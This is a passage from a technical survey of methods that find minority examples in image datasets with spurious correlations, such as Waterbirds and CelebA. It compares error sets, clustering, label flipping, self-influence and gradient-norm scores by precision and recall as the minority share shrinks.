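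The comparison should help more when the two datasets differ more, but in CelebA they are nearly the same. In the training set, 2.0% of men and 24% of women are blond, compared with 2.2% and 25% in the validation set. Han and Zou acknowledge that this similarity makes the dataset difficult and show that accuracy improves when they make the proportions more different. When the proportions are identical, the second term contributes nothing and GIC becomes an ordinary classifier. It is unclear how much the term contributes to the high recall on the original CelebA data.

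A comparison dataset could in principle help at a minority share of zero, where an error set is useless. If the correlation is complete in the training data but absent from the comparison data, GIC can still learn what the shortcut looks like. It could then show that the training set has hardly any minority examples, although it could not supply any. When no separate dataset is available, GIC builds one by resampling the training set using an ordinary model's mistakes. If those mistakes include no minority examples, the resampled data would have the same group proportions as the training set, leaving no difference to learn from. For Waterbirds and CelebA, GIC resamples from the pooled training and validation data because the training data alone gave too few comparison examples.

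### Unclear shortcuts

Some majority examples are hard because their shortcut is unclear. Han and Zou examined the photographs whose shortcut GIC inferred incorrectly. On CelebA, 91.7% of these mistakes were women labeled as men, typically with short hair or a hat that hid long hair. The other 8.3% were men, mostly with long hair, labeled as women. GIC therefore put blond women with short hair in the inferred group of blond men. On Waterbirds, 71.3% of the mistakes were water backgrounds labeled as land, such as ponds with lush vegetation, tree trunks or reflections of trees. The rest were land backgrounds with large blue areas.

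Such photographs can mislead an identification model in the same way. A model that relies on typical gender cues treats a woman with short blond hair as a man and predicts that she isn't blond. Her photograph then enters the error set, even though the researchers' gender label for her fits the spurious correlation with blond hair.

This affects the class-rarity explanation because the two causes overlap in both datasets. Only about a quarter of the Waterbirds training images have a water background. If GIC's mistakes come from these images, a water background is about seven times as likely as a land background to be mistaken for the other. Waterbirds on water may therefore fill the error set partly because water is harder to recognise than land, not only because waterbirds are rare.

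GIC's mistakes cannot settle the question either. Its first term fits the guess to the label, so GIC probably also leans towards common labels, which in these datasets are paired with land and with men. Both of its common mistakes go in that direction. Separating the causes would require a version of Waterbirds with classes of equal size.

### Later detectors and different definitions

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, address class rarity directly. They use CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. They convert the class names into CLIP text features, remove those directions from the image features, and train a linear classifier on what is left. This removes much of the information about the bird, so the classifier has to rely more on the background. During training, they also add the logarithm of each class's share of the data to its score. The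 loss then accounts for class sizes, so the classifier doesn't have to learn a preference for landbirds. As in Just Train Twice, the examples it misclassifies form the inferred minority.

Zhang and Ré's method, contrastive adapters, uses the mistakes CLIP makes without any training on the task. The table compares their results on Waterbirds with the figures above.

| Detector | Image model | Group sought | Recall | Precision |
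|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice (Liu and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | Worst group | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| Just Train Twice (Zhu and colleagues) | CLIP | Worst group | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| Contrastive adapters (Zhu and colleagues) | CLIP | Worst group | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate (Zhu and colleagues) | CLIP | Worst group | 80.4% | 44.3% |
| Just Train Twice (rebuilt above) | ResNet-50 | Whole minority | 49% | 46% |
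| Input blurring (Kumar) | ResNet-50 | Whole minority | 70.4% | 36.6% |

Project-Probe-Aggregate nearly doubles the precision of Just Train Twice on the same network, with slightly better recall. This fits the idea that bias towards the common class causes many of the false positives, but the method changes both the features and the loss, so the gain could come from either.

The high worst-group precision also comes with low recall over the whole minority, which the reported figures do not show. The three recalls on CLIP correspond to 45, 44 and 26 of 56 images, so the worst group is again waterbirds on land. If 45 images are 44.3% of the inferred minority, it has only about 102 members, so it contains at most 57 of the 184 landbirds on water. Assuming that the set covers both classes, as in Just Train Twice, recall over the whole minority is at most 42%.

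Of the two detectors in the last rows, blurring finds more of the minority but also flags 6.4% of the majority. Its r/f is 10.9, compared with 15.9 for the rebuilt error set. If those rates held at a minority share of 0.5%, precision would be 5% for blurring and 7% for the error set.

Some newer papers report only where minority examples end up. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) repeatedly splits each class into an easier and a harder part. It reports that 75.1% of landbirds on water, 70.5% of waterbirds on land and 60.3% of blond men in CelebA reach one particular hard part of their own class. These figures are recalls (74% for the whole Waterbirds minority), so they don't show how many majority images are in the same parts. On a five-class task with coloured digits, the paper also reports that an average of 97.1% of each majority group is in the easiest part of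 its class, so at most 2.9% can be in a hard one, while 83.0% of the minority reach a hard part. At these rates, precision would be at least 22% with a minority share of 1%.

On CelebA, recall depends heavily on the group sought. The rebuilt error set contains 95% of the blond men but only 2% to 5% of the whole minority. This range holds whether the minority also includes non-blond women or non-blond men, and whether or not the two doubtful enrichments are swapped. In every case, non-blond people make up almost the entire minority, and the identification model classifies nearly all of them correctly.

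## How detection changes during training

Recall and the false-flag rate change with every epoch. An untrained two-class model performs at chance, so it misclassifies about half of the minority and half of the majority, and the precision of its error set roughly equals the minority share. A model that has fitted every training example misclassifies none of them. Errors help find minority examples only between these two stages, while the model relies on the spurious correlation and has learned little else.

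After the model learns the shortcut, two overlapping processes remove minority examples from the error set. The model learns more of the core feature, so it classifies some gulls in forests correctly. It also memorises individual images, which lets it classify a particular gull in a particular forest correctly but doesn't help with other gulls in forests. The remaining mistakes don't show which process removed the others.

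### Why the shortcut comes first

Yang and colleagues derive the head start of the shortcut for a two-layer network. In their model, each example is the sum of a core feature, a shortcut and random noise. During the first steps of training the network behaves almost like a linear model, and after t steps the two features contribute to its output in proportion to

core feature: t · C² · (class size) / n

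shortcut: t · S² · D / n

Here C and S are the magnitudes of the two features. D is the number of examples with the shortcut in the class where it is more common, minus the number with it in the other class. In Waterbirds, D is 1,057 − 184 = 873 for water backgrounds and 3,498 − 56 = 3,442 for land backgrounds.

In a minority example the two contributions favour different labels, and the early network gets the example wrong only if the shortcut's contribution is larger. For a gull in a forest this requires 3,442 S² > 1,113 C², so S² must be more than about a third of C². For a finch on a lake it requires 873 S² > 3,682 C², so S² must be more than four times C². These conditions leave out the noise and a constant term that also favours the common class. The difference is consistent with the recalls in the rebuilt error set, which are 87.5% for gulls in forests and 37% for finches on lakes.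 In the theory, it comes entirely from the class sizes.

With two equal classes, the condition becomes (1 − 2π) S² > C². S² then has to exceed 1.11 C² at π = 5% and 1.01 C² at π = 0.5%, so a shrinking minority hardly changes which shortcuts cause mistakes this early in training. Yang and colleagues guarantee that the network's outputs for majority and minority differ early on, but with a weak shortcut the network can still classify the minority correctly, and the error set would then miss the minority completely.

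The nearly linear phase ends after a number of steps proportional to d log d divided by the learning rate, where d is the number of input dimensions. By then, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · R_s/R_c to the output on a majority example, where R_s and R_c are the noise-to-signal ratios of the spurious and core features (the spread of a feature's noise divided by its magnitude). For example, if the ratio for the background, the spurious feature, is a tenth of the ratio for the bird, the core feature, the bird contributes at most about 0.14 to an output that should be +1 or −1. The proof assumes classes of equal size and a minority whose share shrinks as the dataset grows, so it applies to nearly complete correlations.

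After this phase, the loss on the majority is close to zero, so it does little to train the network to use the bird. Yang and colleagues expect the more complex functions that the network learns later to overfit a small minority. Their theorems establish an order of events, but they contain unspecified constants and so do not give an epoch at which to stop training.

### Clustering outputs in the first epochs

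SPARE, which Yang and colleagues built on this theory, uses the gap between outputs directly. It trains a model for an epoch or two, clusters the outputs within each class, and samples the smaller clusters more often in a second round of training. Because it clusters each class separately, a rare class can't dominate the inferred minority the way blond women dominate the CelebA error set. Yang and colleagues checked this on CelebA with Cramér's V, a measure of association between categories, and found that the groups inferred by Just Train Twice correspond mainly to hair colour, while SPARE's correspond mainly to gender.

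The epoch still has to be chosen. For the benchmarks, Yang and colleagues used group labels to choose the epoch that maximised the lowest recall of any group in the validation data. This was epoch 1 for CelebA and epoch 2 for Waterbirds, so the range to search is much smaller than the 1 to 60 epochs they give for other methods.

They also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, frog and insect, which had no shortcut labels. They inspected the clusters by eye at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and found that the network associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. After labelling the backgrounds by hand, they measured minority recall of 92.8% for SPARE and 82.6% for Just Train Twice.

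The clear clusters here come from epoch 8. Yang and colleagues attribute the delay to the network starting from random weights, whereas their benchmark networks had already been trained on other photographs. An epoch that works well for one setup may therefore be far too early for another.

By epoch 8, each class had one cluster with an accuracy of at least 99% and another with an accuracy between 9% and 64%. In the insect class, the network correctly classified 36% of the 7,026 images in the less accurate cluster. An error set would have left out that 36%. Clustering can therefore find minority examples that the model already gets right, though it may also include more ordinary examples.

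### Memorised minority images

You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, looked for the part of a network that memorises minority examples. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way and found the channels (groups of weights that each detect one pattern) with the largest loss gradient for each group. Setting the top one, two or three channels to zero shifted training accuracy by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups and by at most 2.15 points on the majority groups. Replacing the channels' weights with small random values had a similar effect.

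Altering these channels left test accuracy on the minority fairly stable, which suggests that the channels held memorised images and little general knowledge of birds. The channels matter much more to a typical minority image than to a typical majority image, but they affect both groups. A shift of 11.96 points is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and 2.15 points is about 23 images even in the smaller majority group.

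In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) took CelebA images of 100 blond men and 100 other people. For each image, they removed channels one at a time until the model's prediction changed, choosing channels that mattered little for a random batch of other images. Predictions for blond men changed after considerably fewer removals. In about 75% of cases, dropping the channels found for a blond man also raised test accuracy on the worst group.

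The model of You and colleagues had not finished memorising. Its accuracies on training and test images make it possible to work out the error set of a model that they trained for a different purpose:

| Group | Error on training images | Images in the error set | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 2.7% | 93 of 3,498 | 3.0% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 52.2% | 96 of 184 | 64.3% |
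| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 30.4% | 17 of 56 | 43.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 2.4% | 25 of 1,057 | 3.7% |

Across the whole minority, this error set has a recall of 47% (113 of 240) and a precision of 49% (113 of 231). Just Train Twice's rebuilt error set scored almost the same, with 49% recall and 46% precision. But recall of waterbirds on land is 30% in this error set, compared with 87.5% in Just Train Twice's. Two models trained on the same images can therefore find the minority about equally well overall but find very different parts of it.

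The last column gives a rough estimate of how much memorisation reduces detection. If the model would have misclassified training images at the test-set rate had it not trained on them, memorisation removed 12 to 13% of each minority group from the error set. A larger share would be missing even without memorisation, since the model correctly classifies 36% of test landbirds on water and 57% of test waterbirds on land. Core features probably explain many of these correct classifications, though some backgrounds may be unclear.

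### Choosing when to stop

Liu and colleagues varied the number of epochs used to train Just Train Twice's identification model on Waterbirds from 20 to 100. The second model's worst-group accuracy was high when the identification model was trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower with fewer or more epochs, which they attributed to less informative error sets.

The range doesn't carry over to other datasets. On CelebA, only one and two epochs were considered, and one was chosen. Part of the difference comes from dataset size, because 60 epochs on Waterbirds are about 4,500 weight updates and one epoch on CelebA is about 1,270. The identification model also learned more slowly on Waterbirds because its learning rate was a hundredth of the one chosen for standard training and its penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong. With a higher learning rate, the best T would probably be much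 smaller.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of settings depends on group labels. They tuned three methods twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
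|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned without group labels, Just Train Twice loses 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and falls below standard training tuned on the worst group, which reaches 72.6% and 47.2%. The first model's stopping point, T, is only partly responsible, because the same search also sets λ, the learning rate, the weight penalty and the second model's stopping point. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of T. On Waterbirds, a method that infers groups from an early-stopped model reached 79% with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without early stopping.

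A small labeled validation set can be enough. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size (119 images) and still reached 86.9% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, a twentieth (993 images) worked as well as the full set.

The Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful for choosing T because half of the birds in each class have the "wrong" background. If it had the same 5% minority share as the training set, 119 of its images would include about six from the minority. At a share of 0.1%, even the full set of about 1,200 would include only one, leaving almost no minority data for choosing T.

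Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several correction methods with little data and a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set. They found that the shortage of minority examples made model selection and tuning unreliable. They also note that a model can easily overfit a few minority training examples and still systematically misclassify new ones. Such a model's training errors would include few minority examples even though it still relied on the shortcut. Delzer and Bender did not test Just Train Twice, but choosing its parameter T raises the same tuning problem.

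The published precision and recall come from identification models chosen by a search that used group labels. They aren't strict upper limits, because the search maximised the second model's worst-group accuracy, and another epoch might have given a purer error set. But someone without group labels would have no way to find the same epoch. Liu and colleagues report that tuning for average accuracy usually leads to weaker weight penalties and longer training, both of which make it easier for the model to memorise minority examples. They give no precision or recall for models tuned that way, so how much worse detection gets is unknown.

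### Held-out mistakes and label flipping

Classifying each image only with a model that didn't train on it can keep memorisation from emptying the error set. Applying the test error rates of You and colleagues' model to the Waterbirds training groups suggests that this would raise recall of the minority from 47% to 59%, with precision still at about 50%.

Cross-risk minimisation (XRM), the method of Pezeshki and colleagues, goes further and deliberately makes the models rely more on the shortcut. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the data. At every step, each network also classifies the images in the other's half. If its prediction there differs from the label, XRM may replace the label with the prediction, with probability

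(p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1)

where p is the probability that the network gives to its prediction and K is the number of classes. With two classes this is 2p − 1, so a mistake made with 95% confidence changes the label 90% of the time and one made with 60% confidence 20% of the time.

If one network confidently misclassifies a gull in a forest as a landbird, the other network trains on that image as a landbird. The second network then has one fewer counterexample and relies more on the background, so it makes more confident mistakes on gulls in forests in the first network's half. In effect, the flips push the training labels towards a complete correlation, regardless of the initial minority share. When training ends, XRM assigns an example to the inferred minority if either network's prediction differs from the original label.

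XRM does not need a stopping epoch. On Waterbirds, the flips occur almost only in the two minority groups and level off as training converges. Pezeshki and colleagues also choose XRM's other settings without group labels, by taking those that leave the most labels flipped at the end. On Waterbirds, the number of flipped labels correlates strongly with the worst-group accuracy of the model trained afterwards. They report that both the held-out halves and the flipping are essential.

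With the inferred groups, a second model reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. In the XRM paper's comparison, Just Train Twice without group labels reached 71.2% and 48.3%, somewhat higher than in Liu and colleagues' own test. The paper's text describes Just Train Twice as the next best method without group labels, at 58.9% averaged over four datasets, but its table lists BAM at 79.8%, just below XRM's 80.4%.

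XRM assumes that the feature the networks learn most easily is the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues show what happens when this assumption fails, using two versions of the coloured digits whose pooled training data are indistinguishable. Compared with standard training, XRM raised test accuracy from 37% to 71% when the digit's shape was the core feature, but lowered it from 85% to 57% when colour was. No method that sees only the pooled training data can tell the two versions apart, including one that uses an ordinary error set.

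Counting flips has a weakness when the minority is tiny, because every confident held-out mistake adds to the count, including mistakes on unusual majority images or mislabelled images. With almost no minority examples left, the rule could favour the networks that make the most of these other mistakes. The Waterbirds result, at a 5% minority share, doesn't show whether this would happen.

### Blurring images after convergence

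Kumar's detector, by contrast, runs after training has converged. It flags images whose predicted label changes when they are blurred. The idea is that a converged model classifies majority images by one shared rule but has fitted each minority image separately, so its predictions on the minority are more fragile. The blur filter is 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image's width. The test takes two predictions per image and needs no group labels, threshold or stopping epoch.

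Over both minority groups in Waterbirds, its recall is 70.4% and its precision is 36.6%. Its errors follow a different pattern from Just Train Twice's. About 255 of the 293 false flags are landbirds on land, and landbirds are the common class, so a bias against rare waterbirds can't be the cause.

These results could come from fragile memorised predictions, but the effect of blurring on the image is a simpler explanation. Blurring removes the fine detail of the bird but leaves the scene's colours and rough layout, and so most of the background. A model that uses both the bird and the background would then rely on the background, and its prediction would change where the background contradicts the label. This would happen even if the model had learned to recognise gulls by their bills.

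If the model is falling back on the background, blurring should work only when the shortcut is coarser than the core feature. If the shortcut were a small watermark, blurring would erase it, and predictions might change on majority images instead. Damaging the background while leaving the bird sharp would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence comes from a single run on one dataset and includes no comparison with published methods under matched conditions. Kumar also did not test other filter sizes, so the method may have replaced sensitivity to the stopping epoch with sensitivity to the amount of blur. Preliminary runs suggested that the signal is weaker at earlier checkpoints. If so, a user would still need to know that the model had trained for long enough.

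## Experiments that shrink the minority group towards zero

Each audit above describes a dataset at a single minority share. To see what happens as the share falls, researchers build the same dataset several times, usually at shares of 5%, 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 suit this because software adds the colours and the image damage, so researchers can choose any share.

These experiments report detection scores, final accuracy or both. Detection scores describe which examples a method selects. Final accuracy is the test accuracy of the model trained afterwards, and it depends on much besides detection. For example, if minority examples make up 0.5% of the roughly 45,000 training images in Corrupted CIFAR-10, there are about 225 of them. A model might learn little about ten classes from so few images, even if a detector found them all.

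### Self-influence

Jung and colleagues report detection scores at each share. Their detector uses self-influence, which is how much the loss on a training example would rise if the model were retrained without it. Waterbirds has about a thousand images similar to a gull at sea, so removing one of them would barely change its loss. There are few images like a gull in a forest, and a model retrained without that image would probably classify it as a landbird.

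Retraining once for every example would take far too long, so influence functions approximate the result from a single trained model:

self-influence(x) ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on x, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, both with respect to the model's weights. H measures how strongly the training data constrain the weights. Multiplying by its inverse amplifies changes that the other examples barely constrain. Even this takes a lot of computation for a large network, so Jung and colleagues compute g and H for the last layer only.

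In the last layer, g is the difference between the predicted probabilities p and the correct label y, multiplied by the image's feature vector z. Three common scores are therefore closely related:

| Score | Formula | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log of the label's probability | a confident mistake |
| Gradient norm | ‖p − y‖ · ‖z‖ | a mistake on an image with strong features |
| Self-influence | gᵀ H⁻¹ g | the same, if few other examples have similar features |

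Self-influence is a standard tool for finding mislabelled examples. Jung and colleagues expected it to find minority examples too, since both contradict what the model has learned from the majority.

### Precision at each minority share

They compared the scores by top-k precision, with k equal to the true size of the minority. Self-influence computed in the usual way mostly had a precision below 25%. They attribute this to the core feature. A mislabelled gull contradicts everything the model has learned about gulls, while a correctly labelled gull against a desert still looks like a gull, and a biased model makes some use of the bird's appearance.

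On Corrupted CIFAR-10, precision fell markedly as training went on at all four minority shares (0.5% to 5%). Jung and colleagues therefore compute the score after five epochs and train the model with the generalised cross entropy from Learning from Failure, a loss that pushes it further towards the shortcut. They use five epochs on every dataset instead of tuning the number, citing earlier work in which the main direction of a network's weights settled within 500 to 2,000 updates.

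The table compares this early, deliberately biased score with the plain one. Each figure is top-k precision averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Minority share | Plain self-influence | With the early, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 39.4% | 82.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9% | 92.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 50% | 58.7% | 71.8% |
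| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20% | 41.1% | 69.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3% | 38.3% |

The plain scores here are mostly well above 25%, probably because this comparison computes both scores after five epochs of training, whereas researchers usually compute influence after training has converged. If so, stopping early accounts for part of the improvement, and the table mainly shows what the biased loss adds.

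With the biased model, precision rises from 44% to 92% on the digits and falls from 60% to 38% on the objects as the minority shrinks from 5% to 0.5%.

The plain score beats the biased one by 25 points in the last row, an exception to the general pattern. Jung and colleagues say only that the biased score is better or comparable in most cases. The two numbers could have been swapped, but another result makes this unlikely. A swap would give the biased score a top-225 precision of 63.3%, or about 142 minority images in the first 225. But when Jung and colleagues took the 100 highest-scored images of each class with the biased model, the 1,000 images contained only about 133 from the minority. The plain score's results are also erratic, since its precision at 2% is far lower than at 5% or 0.5%.

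Scores also vary within the minority. In BFFHQ, where most young people are women and most old people are men, boys and very elderly women received some of the highest scores. Young men who looked somewhat older and elderly women who looked younger scored lower.

### Choosing 100 images per class

In practice k is unknown, so Jung and colleagues keep only the images that rank in the top 100 of their class in all three runs, which start from different initial weights.

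When there are few minority images, taking 100 images per class limits precision before any filtering. At a minority share of 0.5%, each of the ten classes in Corrupted CIFAR-10 has 22 or 23 minority images. Even a perfect ranking would fill the other 77 or 78 places with majority images, so precision cannot exceed about 22.5%. Lee and colleagues' version of Colored MNIST has about 25 minority images per class, so its limit is about 25%. The recall in the last column below is calculated from the published sizes and precisions.

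| Minority share | Minority images per class | Highest possible precision, one run | Measured precision, one run | Images left after three runs | Precision after three runs | Recall after three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 225 | 100% | 76.3% | 430 | 96.6% | 18% |
| 2% | 90 | 90% | 47.1% | 388 | 86.1% | 37% |
| 1% | 45 | 45% | 24.9% | 267 | 68.2% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 22–23 | 22.5% | 13.3% | 202 | 45.6% | 41% |

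The filtering helps most when the minority is small. At 0.5%, it more than triples precision, from 13.3% to 45.6%, but reduces the number of minority images from about 133 to 92. More than half of the remaining images are still from the majority.

Those remaining majority images are probably hard examples, not random errors. At 0.5%, one run selects about 867 majority images, or 1.9% of the majority. About 110 images appear in all three selections, but fewer than one would be expected if each run picked them at random. Repeating the run removes mistakes that depend on the initial weights, but some majority images score highly every time, and more runs of the same kind would probably keep many of them.

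As the minority share falls from 5% to 0.5%, the number of majority images that survive all three runs grows from about 15 to 110. At a share of 0.1%, Corrupted CIFAR-10 would have about 45 minority images. If 41% of them survived along with 110 majority images, a rough estimate of precision is 14%, compared with at most 4.5% for a single run.

On other datasets, the filtered subsets reach the following precision:

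| Dataset | Minority share | Precision after three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 73.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 97.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 84.6% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 68.2% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 66.3% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 64.3% |

At a minority share of 0.5%, precision ranges from 45.6% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 to 68.2% on Colored MNIST, so the share alone does not determine it. On Colored MNIST, the top k images in the ranking, where k is the number of minority images, have a precision of 92.1%. The filtered subset reaches only 68.2% because, without knowing k, the method starts from four times as many images as the minority contains.

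On Waterbirds, the subset's precision of 64.3% is higher than the 46% of the rebuilt Just Train Twice error set. But the subset is limited to 200 images, so it contains at most 129 of the 240 minority images, a recall of 54%, compared with 49% for the error set.

### Comparison with the base rate

If r and f stayed fixed, the odds of precision would fall in proportion to the odds of the minority share. From the precision measured on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a 5% minority share, one can therefore calculate what precision would be at the other shares if only the share changed.

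| Minority share | Top k: predicted | Top k: measured | 100 per class, one run: predicted | 100 per class, one run: measured | After three runs: predicted | After three runs: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 37% | 50% | 55% | 47% | 92% | 86% |
| 1% | – | – | 38% | 25% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.5% | 13% | 38% | 23% | 13% | 73% | 46% |

Top-k precision falls much less than expected from the base rate, and the precision of the fixed-size subsets falls more. All three columns use the same kind of score, so most of the difference probably comes from how many images each rule selects.

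The top-k rule selects fewer images as the minority shrinks, which makes the cut-off stricter. As the minority's share falls from 5% to 0.5%, recall drops from 60% to 38%, but the false-flag rate drops from 2.1% to 0.3%, so the ratio of recall to false-flag rate (r/f) rises from 29 to 124. The rule of 100 per class always selects 1,000 images. Over the same range, its recall rises from 34% to 59% because the minority now fits into the available places, but its false-flag rate rises from 0.6% to 1.9%, and r/f falls from 61 to 30.

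Going by the base rate alone, top-k precision on Colored MNIST should have fallen from 44% to 7%. Measured precision instead rose to 92%, so the ranking must have become much better as the minority group's share shrank.

None of these figures are for an error set. The size of an error set depends mostly on how many majority images the identification model misclassifies. If that number stays about the same, precision should fall roughly as it would with fixed rates, apart from the effect of any change in recall.

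### Gradient norm and loss

Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, use the gradient norm to decide how often a model sees each example. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set with the generalised cross entropy, so that it relies on the shortcut.
2. For each training example, compute the length of the last-layer gradient of the ordinary loss. Dividing it by the sum over all examples gives the example's sampling probability.
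3. Continue training the same network with the ordinary loss, on batches drawn with these probabilities.

To test whether the score matters, they replaced the gradient norm with the loss and kept everything else the same. They also used the gradient norm in Learning from Failure, which normally compares losses. The table gives final accuracy on Colored MNIST test images whose colours are unrelated to the digits.

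| Method | 0.5% minority | 1% minority | 5% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.9% | 79.1% | 95.1% |
| Sampling by loss | 30.6% | 34.0% | 78.5% |
| Sampling by gradient norm | 96.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Learning from Failure, with loss | 91.4% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Learning from Failure, with gradient norm | 93.3% | 97.6% | 98.4% |

Sampling by loss is 66 points worse than sampling by gradient norm when minority examples make up 0.5% of the training data, and 20 points worse when they make up 5%. Ahn and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm separates minority examples from the majority better than the loss does.

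That may be true, but these are accuracies, and the gap need not come from detection. If the feature vectors are about equally long, loss and gradient norm put examples in nearly the same order, so their top-k precision would be nearly the same, but the sizes of the scores differ much more. If a two-class model gives one image's correct label a probability of 0.3 and another's 0.0001, their losses are 1.2 and 9.2, so sampling by loss would draw the second image almost eight times as often. Their gradient norms differ by a factor of only 1.4, because ‖p − y‖ is bounded. Sampling by loss could therefore draw a few extreme images most of the time, which might also explain why it does worse than standard training. The results for Learning from Failure are consistent with this, since replacing the loss with the gradient norm there adds only 2 points at 0.5% and less at the other shares.

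Ahn and colleagues show histograms in which minority images have larger gradient norms than majority images. They give counts only for a version of the task in which colour is the label and the digit's shape agrees with it in 99.5% of the images. In that version, 59 of the 271 minority images and 225 of the 53,729 majority images had a gradient norm of at least a tenth of the largest one. Using that threshold as a cut-off gives a precision of 21%, a recall of 22% and an enrichment of 41.

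Low recall is expected here because colour is easier to learn than shape, so the network learned the right feature and most minority images had small gradients. Retraining raised accuracy from 90.3% to 98.9%.

### Final accuracy of Just Train Twice

Ahn and colleagues also ran Just Train Twice at three minority shares. They set the upweighting factor to one divided by that share (200 at 0.5%, for example) and tuned the other settings on part of the biased training data, without group labels.

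| Dataset | Minority share | Standard training | Just Train Twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 95.1% | 96.6% | 1.4 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 79.1% | 95.1% | 15.9 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 60.9% | 85.8% | 24.9 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.3% | 45.1% | 5.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.9% | 33.6% | 7.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.1% | 25.3% | 2.3 |

On the digits, the gain grows as the minority shrinks, mostly because standard training leaves more room for improvement. On the objects, the gain almost disappears when the minority share is 0.5%, falling to about twice the standard deviation between runs. This could be because the error set is impure or because there are only 225 minority images to learn from. The gradient-norm method gained 7 points at the same minority share.

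Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. On Colored MNIST with a 1% minority share, Learning from Failure reached 74.0% in Nam and colleagues' own test, 89.5% in Jung and colleagues' test and 96.9% in Ahn and colleagues' test. Ahn and colleagues used a different network and trained every method with random changes to the colours, which directly weakens the shortcut.

### How often the first model misclassifies the minority

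An earlier section gave reasons to expect recall to rise as the correlation tightens, and the accuracy of the biased models partly tests this. Ahn and colleagues report the test accuracy of their first network, which they trained to rely on colour. In a test set where colour is unrelated to the digit, 10% of the images have the matching colour by chance. If the network classifies all of these correctly, the rest of its accuracy must come from images whose colour does not match, which gives its error rate on new minority images.

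| Minority share in training | Accuracy of the biased network | Error rate on new minority images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44.0% | 62% |
| 1% | 19.7% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 18.1% | 91% |

The same calculation on Jung and colleagues' accuracies for standard training on Corrupted CIFAR-10 gives error rates of 66% when the minority share is 5%, 79% at 2%, 83% at 1% and 88% at 0.5%. These are upper estimates because the models probably get some of the matching images wrong.

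On both datasets, the error rate on the minority rises as the minority shrinks, which may explain why the ranking of the digits improved so much. When 5% of the digits have unusual colours, even a deliberately biased network learns enough about shape to classify more than a third of those unusual digits correctly. When only 0.5% do, it learns almost nothing about shape, and the unusually coloured digits stand out clearly.

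For an error set, however, the rise in the minority's error rate offsets little of the fall in its share of the data. As that share drops tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, the error rate rises by a factor of only 1.5 on the digits and 1.3 on the objects. It is already close to 90% at 0.5%, so it can't rise much further at smaller shares. These error rates are also for new images, and a network that memorised its training data would make fewer mistakes on the training images.

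### Seven shortcuts at once

A minority can also be nearly absent when no single correlation is close to complete. Ahn and colleagues built a version of the digits with seven shortcuts. Each image shows a digit, a letter, a piece of clothing and a Japanese character, each in its own colour. The digit is the label, and each of the other seven features agrees with it in 90%, 80% or 70% of the images, independently of the others.

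The minority share for each shortcut is then 10%, 20% or 30%, far above the levels discussed so far. But an image that contradicts one shortcut usually agrees with most of the others. If a model gave all seven the same weight, it would misclassify mainly images that contradict at least four of them. These make up 0.27% of the training set at a share of 10% (about 150 of 55,000 images), 3.3% at 20% and 12.6% at 30%. The expected number of images that contradict all seven is 0.006 at 10% and 12 at 30%.

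| Minority share for each shortcut | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Sampling by gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 87.6% | 89.9% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.7% | 68.0% | 89.1% |
| 10% | 25.2% | 19.2% | 25.3% | 61.4% |

At 10%, Just Train Twice does no better than standard training and Learning from Failure does worse. Sampling by gradient norm does far better than all three. Ahn and colleagues don't report which images each method emphasised, so the reason is unclear. A graded score may help when images contradict some shortcuts and agree with others, because an error set records only whether the final prediction was wrong.

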